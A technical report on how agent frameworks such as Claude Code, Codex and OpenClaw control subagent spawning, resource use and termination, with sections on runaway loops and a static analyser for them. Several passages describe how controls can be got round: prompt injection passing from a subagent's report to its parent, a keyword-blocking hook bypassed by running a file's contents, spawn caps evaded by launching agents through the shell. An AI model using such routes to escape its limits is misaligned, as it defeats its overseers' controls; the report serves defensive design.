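# Resource control and termination authority over subagents in agent frameworks

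## Parent agents, subagents and the powers between them

An agent framework is software that lets a large language model act. On its own, the model takes in text and returns text. The framework gives it a task, carries out the actions specified in its output, such as reading a file or running a command, and feeds back the results. A model running in this cycle is an agent. Several frameworks also let one agent start, or spawn, others. These include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which people use mainly for programming, and the open-source framework OpenClaw. The new agent is a subagent, or child, and the agent that spawned it is its parent.

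Every subagent costs money to run, and many can change files, send messages or spawn subagents of their own. A framework therefore needs rules on who may spawn subagents, what a subagent may access, how many resources it may use and who may stop it. These rules can be weak in practice. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) built working attacks on a standard installation of OpenClaw. Among other faults, the attacks exploited missing control over resources and a subagent's ability to terminate an agent outside its authority.

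### The agent loop

In the worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. The framework sends this request to the model with standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run the test command. The framework runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model's second reply contains calls to read two files, and its third contains calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, which then pass. The fourth reply contains no tool call, which ends the loop. Codex works the same way: each reply from the model is either a final message or a tool call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

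The model can only request actions, such as editing a file, and the framework has to execute them. Before executing a request, the framework can check it and allow or refuse it. The place where this check happens is called an enforcement point. If the framework refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

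The model also keeps nothing between calls, so the prompt for each call has to contain the whole history so far. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each cycle adds *k* more, then *n* calls send

*np + k·n(n − 1)/2* tokens in total.

Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per cycle. Four calls send 52,000 tokens in total and forty calls send 1.96 million, about 38 times the input for ten times the calls. Bolin confirms that the data Codex sends grows quadratically over a conversation. When prompt caching succeeds, the model's work grows only linearly, because the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt.

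Conversation history is also limited by the context window, the most tokens a model can handle in one call. Near that limit, the framework compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. A rule that exists only as an instruction can therefore disappear from the model's context.

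### Why a parent delegates

Suppose the root agent, the first agent of a run, needs one fact from a test log of 50,000 tokens. If it reads the log itself, the log stays in its history, and the next thirty calls include a total of 1.5 million tokens of log. If a subagent reads the log and returns a 500-token summary, those thirty calls include only 15,000 tokens of summary. The subagent still uses tokens to read the log, but it can then end, so later calls don't include the log. Anthropic describes the main use for a subagent as a side task that would flood the main conversation with material nobody will look at again.

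Children can also work at the same time. The first goal listed in OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* is to run research and slow tools in parallel without blocking the main run. A child can have a narrow role, with its own system prompt, fewer tools and perhaps a cheaper model.

Subagents do not always bring these gains. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for Codex users, warns that subagent workflows consume more tokens than comparable runs with a single agent. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of adding subagents to a company's own system, reports that they mattered little to its existing workflows but later proved very useful where ordinary code ran the process and handed single decisions to a model. The engineer also doubts that giving subagents less access makes a system meaningfully safer. This is one person's experience with one system, and it concerns usefulness more than risk.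 Still, the doubt about safety has some merit, because a restricted subagent sends its report to a parent that may have far more access.

### A tree of four agents

This report uses one small example throughout. A developer asks a root agent, R, to get a code change ready for release. R spawns A to review the change and B to run the tests. A suspects a security fault and spawns C to check whether it is real.

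```
R   root agent, started by the developer
├── A   reviews the change
│   └── C   checks one suspected fault
└── B   runs the tests
```

R and everything below it form an agent tree. Cai and colleagues define such a structure as a set of agents and a set of parent–child pairs, here {R, A, B, C} and {(R, A), (R, B), (A, C)}. They assume that each subagent has exactly one parent. Because a path also leads from R to every other agent, the structure has no loops, and there is only one route from any agent back to R. A and B are one level below R, and C is two levels below.

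### From the spawn call to the end of a subagent

A's model requests C by writing a tool call, just as it would to read a file. *Building an internal agent* describes a system in which the call takes three arguments: the name of a predefined agent, a prompt, and the files the child may see. In Claude Code, the parent's model writes a task message summarising the job.

The framework then checks the request. Claude Code can refuse it because A is already at the lowest permitted level, because too many subagents are running, because the run has reached its spending limit, or because none of the tools listed for C exist. If it refuses, it sends A an error message and does not create the child.

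If the check succeeds, the framework creates C. In the model of Cai and colleagues, this step adds C to the set of agents and (A, C) to the set of pairs. It also sets C's role, its capabilities (recorded permissions to perform named actions), how much of A's memory it inherits, and whether it lasts for one bounded task or for longer duties. Claude Code starts a subagent with an empty conversation, except for a fork, which starts with a copy of its parent's conversation. According to Anthropic, a C that is not a fork would receive its own system prompt, the task message and, for most types of subagent, the project's standing instruction files, but none of the exchange between R and the developer. A Codex child inherits its parent's sandbox policy, the settings that confine commands to certain folders and control their network access.

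C now runs its own loop, and A may wait for it or carry on in the meantime. If C attempts an action that no existing permission covers, Claude Code prompts the user in the main session and names the subagent making the request. Codex does much the same in interactive use. According to OpenAI, if no one is available to answer, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent.

C's report is its final message, and A sees that message but not the work behind it. In OpenClaw, a spawn command returns an identifier immediately, and the result arrives later as an announcement. Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates the framework's own messages and adds a header to the report saying that any instructions or claims of approval in it do not carry the user's authority. The scan does not determine whether the content is malicious.

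C ends when it finishes, fails or reaches its turn limit, or when someone stops it. Even then, Claude Code keeps the transcript, and a later message can start a new run of C under the same identifier. A command that C launched in the background can also keep running after C's turn is over. OpenClaw makes only a "best-effort" attempt to close the browser tabs and processes that a finished subagent opened.

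### Four powers, and two kinds of rule

The four powers in this sequence are spawning an agent, granting it tools, limiting what it consumes, and stopping it. The same party need not hold all four. Cai and colleagues list spawning, killing and delegating as separate capabilities, so a framework built on their model could let A create C without letting A stop C. Claude Code does the reverse for a background subagent at the lowest permitted level, which loses the tool that spawns agents but keeps the tool that stops running tasks.

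Each power can also rest on either of two kinds of rule. An instruction is text in a prompt, which the model may or may not follow. An enforced rule takes effect in software outside the model, whatever the model writes. Applied to the example:

| Power | As an instruction | As an enforced rule |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| To spawn | R's prompt tells it to use at most two helpers | The framework withholds the spawn tool from A, so C cannot exist |
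| To grant tools | A tells C to read files and change none | The framework gives C neither an editing tool nor a shell |
| To limit consumption | A tells C to finish within ten searches | The framework ends C's loop after ten rounds of tool use |
| To stop | R sends B a message asking it to wrap up | The framework ends B's loop, whatever B's model would have done next |

Published descriptions of a product do not always make clear whether a rule is enforced by code or given to the model as an instruction. OpenAI writes that Codex spawns subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them. This condition most likely rests on an instruction, because ordinary code cannot interpret a user's message to decide whether it asks for subagents. In OpenClaw, an agent has the spawn tool only if its tool policy includes it, regardless of how the agent interprets its prompt. A single refusal can combine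 enforcement and instruction. When a Claude Code session reaches its limit on running subagents, the framework blocks the next spawn and returns an error message that includes an instruction not to retry.

The two kinds also reach subagents differently. If the developer tells R in conversation to leave a certain folder alone, A and C won't know unless each parent repeats the instruction in its task message. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule in Claude Code's settings that denies a particular command applies to both the main conversation and its subagents, so no parent has to pass it on.

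Enforcement also has gaps, because a check covers only what its author wrote it to cover. In Anthropic's example, a subagent may query a database but not alter it. Before each shell command, the framework runs a short script that searches the command for seven words, including INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, and blocks the command if it finds one. The model cannot override this check. But a command that has the database run the contents of a file would pass, because the script searches only the command, not the file. And on macOS and Linux, if the developer forgets to mark the script as executable, it fails and blocks nothing. Codex's sandbox is similarly limited. The prompt describes the sandbox to the model, but the sandbox confines only the built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must supply their own safeguards.

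The framework, the operating system and the model provider can each enforce limits on agents. The framework tracks the tree of agents, so it can apply different rules to A and C. But its spending controls may be off. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the caps on turns and dollars both default to no limit. If the developer sets a dollar cap, the children's spending counts toward it, and once the run reaches the cap, the framework blocks further spawns and stops the subagents still running in the background. The operating system can deny a command access to a file without identifying which agent sent it. The model provider can reject requests. Anthropic counts subagents' requests toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so C's requests can use up what R needs to finish. Such a limit doesn't distinguish between agents, but it holds even if the framework has a fault.

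Some checks are enforced but depend on a model's judgment. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model acts as a classifier and approves or denies actions. The agent cannot skip this check, but the classifier can misread the text it is given and make the wrong decision.

Stopping a subagent shows why the difference matters. A Codex user can ask Codex to stop a running subagent, but a model has to read the request and act on it. A Claude Code user can instead select the subagent in a list and press a key, which involves no model. Claude Code also treats a stop differently depending on who made it. If R's model stopped B, a later message from R can resume B. If the developer stopped B, Claude Code rejects R's message with a notice that the agent was cancelled, unless the developer has since resumed B. Claude Code thus gives the developer's stop priority over the parent's, so termination authority,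 the right to stop a given agent, differs from the technical ability to stop it.

### How far the comparison with processes holds

Operating systems have managed similar trees of processes since the 1960s. A process is a running program with its own memory. It can create child processes, and the operating system limits the resources each may use and can end any of them. Much of the vocabulary of agent frameworks, including "spawn", "kill" and "orphan", comes from operating systems, as do many of the remedies in later sections.

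An agent differs from a process in what determines its next step. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An engineer can inspect a program's instructions before it runs, but C's course of action does not exist until C has read its task and the code it is working on. Before then, an engineer can test only the model that will generate that course. Foster's paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment, but the loop described above supports it, because the next action in every cycle depends on all the text so far.

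That text includes material from strangers. A conventional program processes its input without obeying it, but an agent interprets a web page or another agent's report with the same machinery it uses for its principal's instructions. Foster calls this control-data ambiguity. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the ambiguity by planting text that redirects the agent. If C reads a file containing such text and repeats it in its report, the text reaches A, which can spawn subagents. No process has broken into another's memory, so operating system isolation does not detect an attack. Operating system permission checks do not help much either, because A may be able to carry out the planted instructions. Foster therefore separates capability from authority, since being able to delete a database does not give an agent its principal's authority to delete it for every goal.

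An agent's cost is also harder to predict than a program's. A program's running time depends on its input, but someone can analyse the code beforehand. An agent's bill depends on how much it chooses to read and write, and everything it reads adds to the price of later calls. An operating system usually enforces a limit by killing or refusing a process at the moment it goes over. Foster argues that this can come too late for an agent, after it has spent the money or taken a step nobody can undo, and he calls for controls that predict consumption and act beforehand. Ending an agent also throws away context that cost money to build up. If the developer stops A halfway through its review and starts a replacement, the new agent has to read the change again and may not suspect the same fault.

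## Spawning rights and limits on the number of subagents

A framework checks a spawn request before creating the subagent, so the parent's model cannot override a refusal. The framework can check whether the parent has the spawn tool, which type of agent it requested, the parent's depth in the agent tree, how many agents are running, and how many the run has already started. It can also end a subagent after a set time. Developers who limit one of these quantities often leave another unlimited. For instance, Claude Code caps the number of subagents running at once but not the total number a session may start.

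### The spawn tool and the types it may start

An agent can request a child only if it has a tool for doing so. Claude Code calls this tool Agent, and a developer can withhold it from a subagent by leaving it out of the subagent's tool list. A subagent defined without a tool list inherits Agent along with the other tools. Anthropic suggests withholding Agent from a reviewer that should stay read-only. If A in the example tree lacked the tool, it would have to check the suspected fault itself instead of requesting C.

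OpenClaw grants the spawn tool according to a subagent's depth. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* calls a subagent at the lowest permitted level a leaf and one above that level an orchestrator. An orchestrator gets the spawn tool and three tools for inspecting other sessions, while a leaf gets none of them. OpenClaw applies the current depth cap to existing sessions too, so lowering it takes the spawn tool away from subagents that already have it.

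An agent with the spawn tool may use it any number of times unless another rule limits this. An agent without the tool may still be able to start other agents through the shell, because a shell command can launch Claude Code. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code mentions sessions launched by command from inside other sessions. These launches do not use the Agent tool, and Anthropic describes the concurrency limit as blocking only spawns made with that tool. A developer who wants to prevent further agents therefore probably has to restrict the shell as well.

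A framework can also restrict which types of agent a parent may start, where each type is a predefined agent with its own prompt and tools. If a developer runs a Claude Code session as a custom agent and lists "worker" and "researcher" as its permitted types, a request for any other type fails. The same list has no effect in a subagent's definition, because Claude Code ignores the names and checks only whether the subagent has the spawn tool. So even if the session's main agent may start only reviewers, a reviewer with the spawn tool can start other types unless the session's settings deny them. A type list also doesn't limit how many agents of a permitted type a parent can start.

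### How depth and width multiply

A depth cap is the maximum number of subagent levels a framework allows below the root agent. C is two levels below R, so the example tree needs a depth cap of at least two.

On its own, a depth cap does not bound the size of the tree, because R could still start any number of children on the first level. Suppose, then, that each agent may also have at most *b* children. R has at most *b* children, each of those has at most *b* of its own, which makes *b²* on the second level, and so on down to *bᵈ* on level *d*. The largest possible number of descendants is

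*N = b + b² + … + bᵈ*.

Multiplying both sides by *b* and subtracting the original line leaves *bN − N = bᵈ⁺¹ − b*, which gives

*N = b(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1)* for *b* greater than 1.

With *b* = 1, the tree is a single chain and *N = d*. OpenClaw defaults to five active children per agent and a depth of five, and the limit on active children can be raised to 20. The table assumes that every agent uses its full allowance once and that each subagent consumes 50,000 tokens.

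| Depth cap | Descendants with 5 children each | Tokens used by those descendants | Descendants with 20 children each |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| 1 | 5 | 250,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.5 million | 420 |
| 3 | 155 | 7.75 million | 8,420 |
| 4 | 780 | 39 million | 168,420 |
| 5 | 3,905 | about 195 million | 3,368,420 |

A real tree reaches these ceilings only if every agent above the lowest level spawns as many subagents as it can, which few tasks require. The ceilings still matter because they show how many agents the settings would allow if something went wrong.

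Removing a level usually lowers the ceiling more than allowing each agent one fewer child. At a depth of five, lowering *b* from five to four reduces the ceiling from 3,905 to 1,364. Removing one level instead reduces it to 780, because four in five of the 3,905 agents are on the lowest level.

### Limits on agents alive at once

OpenClaw's limit of five applies to *active* children. When B finishes its tests, R has a free slot and can spawn a replacement, and the limit does not restrict how often R does this. If every agent fills each of its *b* slots *r* times, it has *rb* children over its life, and the ceiling becomes

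*rb + (rb)² + … + (rb)ᵈ*.

If each agent has five slots and uses each one twice, a tree of depth two can contain 110 subagents over the run instead of 30, and a tree of depth five can contain 111,110 instead of 3,905. A cap on active children does not limit *r*, the number of times each slot is used. At depth five, the cap therefore limits the subagents alive at one time to 3,905, but it does not limit how many the run can create and somebody has to pay for.

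A concurrency cap limits the agents running at the same time within a stated scope, whichever agent started them. In Claude Code the scope is one session and the default is 20. Spawns by R and spawns by A draw on the same 20 slots, so a deeper tree does not get more of them. The cap has exceptions, however, which Anthropic lists:

- Claude Code does not enforce it in sessions that use the ultracode setting.
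- A subagent that the user starts with the `/subtask` command occupies a slot, but the cap never blocks it.
- Resuming a finished subagent takes a slot without any check, so resumed subagents can push the running count above 20.
- Agents in workflows and agent teams follow separate limits.

Workflows are an exception. According to Anthropic, a workflow is a script written by the model that can direct dozens to hundreds of subagents. Users can choose a size for workflows, and since 24 July 2026 the default has been to aim for fewer than 15 agents. According to the changelog, this setting is a guideline, and Claude Code does not enforce it as a cap.

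OpenClaw changed the scope of its subagent cap in autumn 2026 but kept the default at eight. On 9 September, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* described this as a global cap, and a second copy of the documentation had the same wording a day later. By 25 October, OpenClaw described it as eight concurrent child runs *per spawning session*. A nested orchestrator now has its own allowance, so its children no longer compete with R's for slots.

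Under the September rule, no more than eight subagents could execute at once, however large the tree. Under the October rule, each parent may have eight children executing, but the separate limit of five active children takes effect first. For ordinary spawns, the limit of eight therefore has no practical effect until someone raises the limit of five. The October settings would allow all 3,125 subagents on the lowest level of a full tree to run at the same time, though the machine or the model provider's rate limits would presumably prevent this. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* states that its concurrency caps do not limit the total for the Gateway, the server process whose resources all the subagents share, and that subagents run through Codex follow Codex's own limits, which OpenClaw's queues do not govern.

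Frameworks also differ in what happens at the cap. Claude Code refuses to spawn another subagent. OpenClaw accepts a run above its execution limit and queues it until a slot is free, so the cap delays the work without reducing it. OpenAI's release notes record a change to Codex that puts the thread limit in the spawn tool's description, so the model is told the limit beforehand. That may prevent some futile requests, but the model can still make them.

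A limit on running subagents also depends on what counts as running. Codex counts open threads, and OpenAI tells users that they can ask Codex to close completed ones, which suggests that a finished subagent may hold its slot until someone does. In OpenClaw, a run may have no recorded end, perhaps because the Gateway crashed. OpenClaw keeps counting such a run if it can verify that something is still executing it. Otherwise, it stops counting the run after two hours or after the run's timeout plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. Without this rule, dead runs would fill the slots permanently. The count is therefore an estimate, and OpenClaw's documentation warns against treating it as proof that a subagent is live.

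### Total spawns and running time

A cap on total spawns prevents unlimited replacement of subagents. On 17 July 2026, Anthropic added a default cap of 200 subagents per session to Claude Code to stop "runaway delegation loops", according to its changelog. If each subagent uses 50,000 tokens, 200 use 10 million, regardless of the tree's shape. The cap did not limit how much any one subagent consumed. It also counted useful and useless spawns equally, so a session that wasted its first 200 could not start more until the user reset the count with the `/clear` command.

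Anthropic has since dropped its limit on the total number of subagents in a session, according to the Claude Code documentation as of 23 November 2026. OpenClaw documents a limit on the total only for Swarm groups, a separate arrangement in which a parent collects results from many children. By default, a group may have up to 50 children at a time, of which 32 may be running, and up to 200 over its life. Ordinary subagents started by those children are subject to the ordinary rules.

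A timeout ends a subagent that has run too long. OpenClaw's documentation gives 900 seconds as an example setting, and zero means no timeout. Codex has an experimental feature that reads a CSV file and starts one worker per row, with a default timeout of 1,800 seconds per worker. A concurrency cap limits how many of these workers run at once, but not how many run in total. A file with 1,000 rows leads to 1,000 workers, and if six run at a time and each uses its full half hour, the batch lasts more than 83 hours.

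A timeout on each subagent also doesn't limit how many a parent can start. It limits how long each one runs, but high totals come from subagents that finish quickly. A time limit on the whole run does limit the total. If a run lasts for time *T*, at most *c* subagents run at once, and each takes at least time *t*, the run can start roughly *cT/t* of them. With Claude Code's 20 slots and subagents that take four minutes each, an unattended eight-hour overnight run could start 2,400 subagents and use 120 million tokens, at the same assumed 50,000 each.

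Even this bound fails if the timeout covers only the parent. In OpenClaw, children keep running after their parent finishes or times out, so C would continue after A timed out. Stopping A's descendants along with A requires a separate rule, called a cascade stop. Turn limits similarly restrict one agent's loop, while limits on tokens or money directly cap usage or spending, which all these counts can only approximate.

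### Default settings and their history

The three products had the following defaults on the dates shown.

| Limit | OpenClaw, 25 October 2026 | OpenAI Codex, 17 June 2026 | Claude Code, 23 November 2026 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Depth cap | 5 levels (adjustable from 1 to 5) | 1 level | 3 levels |
| Active children per parent | 5 (adjustable from 1 to 20) | No separate cap | No separate cap |
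| Concurrency cap | 8 child runs per spawning session | 6 open threads | 20 subagents per session, with exceptions |
| Total spawns | 200 per Swarm group; no documented cap on ordinary subagents | No documented cap | No cap |
| Timeout per subagent | Optional | 1,800 seconds for CSV workers | None among the subagent settings; an optional turn limit |

With these defaults, Claude Code and OpenClaw would allow the example tree, but Codex would not, because A is already at the only permitted level and could not spawn C.

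Codex's limits have changed the least of the three. OpenAI's code change *Add configurable agent spawn depth* turned the depth cap into a setting and made Codex reject values below one. OpenAI documented limits of six threads and one level of depth in April 2026, and both were the same in June.

OpenClaw's default was also cautious at first. Change 14447, which introduced nested subagents, included a depth check. In the documentation for version 2026.2.17, the default was one level, and users had to opt in to a second. OpenSkyNet, a project built on OpenClaw's code, still had a default of one on 1 May 2026. According to a comment in its code, developers should keep first-level subagents as leaves unless the configuration explicitly allows nesting. OpenClaw raised its own default to five sometime between February and 9 September. OpenSkyNet's default is only weak evidence that the increase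 came after May, since a derived project can carry old code for months. The September documentation gives no reason for the change, but advises users to set a lower depth if they want leaves sooner.

Anthropic has both loosened and tightened Claude Code's default on subagent spawning. Version 2.1.172, presented in Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026), first let subagents spawn their own subagents, with a cap of five levels to prevent runaway trees. The cap initially covered only subagents running in the background. A chain of foreground subagents, each blocking its parent until it finished, could grow without limit until a later release applied the same cap. Anthropic also fixed depth tracking so that resumed subagents regained their original depth and forks counted toward the cap.

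On 17 July, Anthropic capped total spawns at 200. On 21 July, it capped concurrent subagents at 20 and turned nesting off by default. In *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, Ishikawa (2026) classed the nesting change as breaking and advised anyone who relied on several levels of subagents to consider setting the depth themselves. On 24 July, Anthropic raised the default depth again, to three. In the changelog, Anthropic explains the new caps as protection against runaway loops and unbounded fan-out, but gives no reason for either change to the depth. It may have decided that the concurrency cap made some nesting acceptable again.

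### Nested subagents or leaves only

Anthropic recommends nesting when a delegated task splits into parallel parts, such as a review where the reviewer starts one verifier per finding. Suppose the reviewer finds ten suspected faults, and each check means reading 40,000 tokens of code and takes three minutes. If the reviewer does every check itself, it reads 400,000 tokens over 30 minutes. If it spawns ten children that each return a 500-token report, it reads 5,000 tokens and waits three minutes. Under OpenClaw's limit of five active children, the checks would take two rounds, or six minutes.

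Much of this gain is available without nesting. A could end its review with a list of ten suspicions, and R could start the ten verifiers. The checks would still run in parallel with the same number of subagents, but R would have to write ten task messages from A's summary, without having read the code itself, and then read ten reports. This is little extra work for one review, but it grows with the size of the job. If R ran 20 reviews with ten suspicions each, it would read 200 verifier reports, or 100,000 tokens, instead of the 20 summaries it would read with nesting.

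OpenAI advises users to keep Codex at one level unless they specifically need recursive delegation. It warns that with a higher depth, broad instructions to delegate can turn into repeated fan-out, which uses more tokens and time and puts more load on the user's machine. In the example, if the developer tells R to split its work among helpers, and R copies that instruction into its task messages, A and B may split their work as well, and so may their children. OpenAI adds that the thread cap does not remove the risk to cost and predictability. Anthropic addressed a related fault in a release of 7 July 2026, which made subagents less likely to pass their entire task on to another subagent. Doing so adds an agent and a report without dividing the work. A leaf cannot do this because it has no spawn tool.

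Extra levels also give the root agent a less direct view of the evidence. In OpenClaw, results travel up one level at a time, and each parent combines its children's results before reporting to its own parent. R would see only A's restatement of C's finding, so it would have little evidence for detecting a mistake by C. Anthropic advises against using a subagent where speed matters or where stages of work share a lot of context, because a new subagent may need time to gather what its parent already knows. A nested tree can repeat that delay at every level.

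These arguments rest on the companies' own advice and on arithmetic, not on measurements of the same work done both ways. Based on the arithmetic, preventing subagents from spawning others seems a sensible default when nothing caps total spawns, because each further level can multiply the maximum number of subagents. A firm cap on the total mostly answers the objection about cost, since 200 subagents cost about the same in one level as in three, but it doesn't answer the objection about second-hand reports. A developer can also decide agent by agent. In Claude Code, A can keep the spawn tool to launch its verifiers, while B, which only runs tests, goes without it.

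## How loops and spawning run away

An agent that cannot spawn can still run up a large bill. Suppose B runs the tests, one fails because an outside service is down, and B runs them again. Each repeat adds another model call to the bill and returns the same failure. B keeps spending until the service recovers or a limit ends the loop.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop. It requires a path through the program that leads back to a costly action, usually a model call, or to one that enlarges the stored history. Whether the path repeats must depend on something known only at run time, such as the model's output, a tool's result or an error, and the path as a whole must have no fixed limit. "Infinite" means only that nothing guarantees an end. B's loop would stop if the service came back after ten minutes, but nobody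 can say beforehand how many calls B will have made by then.

### A tool-call loop in working software

Hou and colleagues take their main example from bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions sends requests to models from the provider Moonshot and handles their web searches. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
status = none
while status is none or status is "tool_calls":
    reply  = model(history)
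    status = reply.status
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call is a web search:
            add reply and a tool message to history
        else:
            break        # leaves the inner loop only
return reply
```

The outer loop calls the model and reads a status from the reply. If the model requests a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history, then calls the model again because the status is "tool_calls". If the model requests any other tool, `break` exits only the inner loop. The status is still "tool_calls", so the function sends the model the same history again.

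The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. The function sets no maximum number of calls and no time limit, so the model's output alone determines when that happens. A counter could end the outer loop after, say, ten rounds, whatever the model wrote.

Each search also lengthens the history, so later rounds send more tokens. In the earlier agent loop example, the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per cycle, reaching 200,000 on the 96th call. By then the loop has sent about 10.1 million tokens in total. If the model's context window is 200,000 tokens, the next request is too long and fails, which ends the loop by accident. Compaction removes even this limit by shortening the history.

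### Retries, conversations and whole-task delegation

A retry loop repeats a step until the result passes a check. In LiteRAG, another project that Hou and colleagues examined, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until a parser accepts one. When the parser rejects a plan, the code discards the error and repeats the same model call.

Code like this can look safe in testing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the loop needs 1/*q* attempts on average, and it needs more than *n* with probability (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. With *q* = 0.9, the average is 1.1 attempts, and the chance of needing more than five is one in 100,000. But attempts that send the same prompt to the same model are not independent. If the model keeps producing a format that the parser cannot read, *q* is effectively zero for that request. An assistant published by NVIDIA has this problem, and each failure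 also makes its next attempt more expensive. When the model's reply is empty or malformed, the code appends a request for real output to the message history and calls the model again.

Agents can also keep each other running by replying to each other's messages. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), an agent acting for a student and one acting for a professor exchanged over a hundred messages per run to arrange a meeting that needed only a few. They had already booked the meeting but went on trading pleasantries and acknowledgments. When several teaching assistants had to agree on a group meeting, agents running on a second model failed in every run, sometimes because they never settled on a time. These agents were honest, and no attacker was involved.

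Spawning can create a loop in which no single agent visibly repeats itself. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' context, warns that an agent may pass its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, and that the subagent may do the same, so the chain grows without any agent doing any work. A depth cap would end such a chain, but LCM has none. Instead, it requires a subagent to state, before spawning another, which part of the work it will hand over and which part it will keep.

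The LCM paper reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation and concludes that the rule is sufficient in practice. One evaluation without failures is limited evidence for that conclusion. The model might also satisfy the rule with a vague or trivial statement of the work it will keep, since it writes that statement itself.

The risk of runaway spawning depends on how much a subagent inherits from its parent. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a design in which every subagent has the same tools, planning and spawning ability as its parent, and can spawn subagents of its own when it meets a complex entry in its data. This lets the tree of agents adapt to the difficulty of the task, but its growth then depends partly on a model's judgment of what counts as complex, so a fixed limit has to come from something other than that judgment.

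### Turn, iteration and recursion limits

Most frameworks offer a counter that ends a loop after a set number of rounds, but they differ in what they count. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the turn limit counts only rounds in which the model uses a tool. Anthropic notes that in the failing-tests example from the start of this report, a limit of two would have stopped the agent after it read the files but before it edited them. A limit that is too low therefore wastes work the developer has already paid for.

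In OpenAI's Agents SDK, one agent can hand a task to another. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the framework then runs the same loop with the new agent and raises an error if the loop exceeds the turn limit. Two agents that keep handing a task back and forth therefore share one turn limit. Two other frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI, call their limits iteration limits. According to Hou and colleagues, LangChain warns developers that disabling its limit may cause an infinite loop.

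LangGraph, a framework from the company behind LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* describes the framework's "recursion limit" as a maximum number of steps, which programs often reach because of an infinite loop. Despite its name, the limit does not restrict levels of subagents. An answer to nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, specifies that it counts supersteps, which are rounds of the graph in which several nodes may run in parallel. A round that starts ten subagents at once therefore counts the same as a round that starts one.

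On the same forum page, nirgi reports that when an agent reaches the limit and LangGraph raises its error, the calling program does not get the partial result. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, subagents in Google's Gemini CLI coding agent have their own turn limits and a deadline, and a subagent that reaches the deadline gets one final turn to produce its output.

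Each of these counters limits only the loop it counts. Suppose R asks B to fix the code, checks the result, and starts B again whenever the check fails. B may make at most ten calls per run, but the count restarts from zero with each run. If R repeats the cycle 50 times, B can make up to 500 calls without exceeding its limit. Hou and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a turn limit on an inner agent does not bound an outer loop that evaluates its work. If instead R may start B only five times but B has no limit, a single run of B can continue indefinitely.

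Even when every loop has a limit, nested limits multiply. If R tries a task up to three times, its child tries each part up to three times, and a grandchild does the same, the lowest step can run 27 times. The developer who set each limit to three may never have calculated that total. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce a limit at the level where the repetition arises, turn it on by default, and carry it along the whole path.

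### Searching code for unbounded loops

To find these loops before they run, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a static analyser, which examines a program's source code without executing it. A search for the word `while` would not be enough. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a cycle by declaring that one step follows another, with no loop written anywhere in the code. IAL-Scan works in five stages:

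1. It reads a project's Python files and records loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored state, exits and limits in a common format. It also translates the conventions of eight agent frameworks into this format, so a declared link between two LangGraph steps becomes a possible transition.
2. It builds a directed graph from these records, with an arrow wherever execution can pass from one action to another.
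3. It looks for strongly connected components, groups of actions in which each one can reach all the others. Any such group contains a possible cycle. IAL-Scan drops cycles that no agent can reach, cycles without a costly action or growing state, and familiar harmless ones, such as code that reads a list page by page.
4. For each remaining cycle, it identifies what determines whether the cycle continues and checks whether a limit applies to the whole path. In the bisheng function, it records the exit but does not count it as a limit, because it depends on the model.
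5. A language model reviews the surviving cases. It can remove a case but cannot add one.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories of agent software, containing 33.4 million lines of Python. The first four stages produced 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers inspected each one independently and settled disagreements through discussion. In 47 projects, they confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops, which fall into six patterns.

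| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Retry without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycle without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the same process without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

Hou and colleagues also classified the loops' root causes, and a loop could have more than one. In 28 cases a tool's result controlled whether the loop retried, in 26 the model's output controlled whether it ended, in 23 an exit was missing, and in 19 the stored state grew with each round. All 68 loops lacked a strong limit, since the researchers confirmed only loops that lacked one. LangGraph and AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for conversations between agents, account for 45 of the 68, but they may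 not be riskier than the other frameworks, since more of the scanned projects may use them.

The six rejected findings were loops with limits that IAL-Scan had failed to recognise. One used a framework's default of three iterations, and another kept its counter outside the loop body. IAL-Scan also missed seven loops that the researchers found when they checked 239 further alerts from two other methods, a coding agent and a language model that read files one by one. IAL-Scan's own language-model stage is unstable, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

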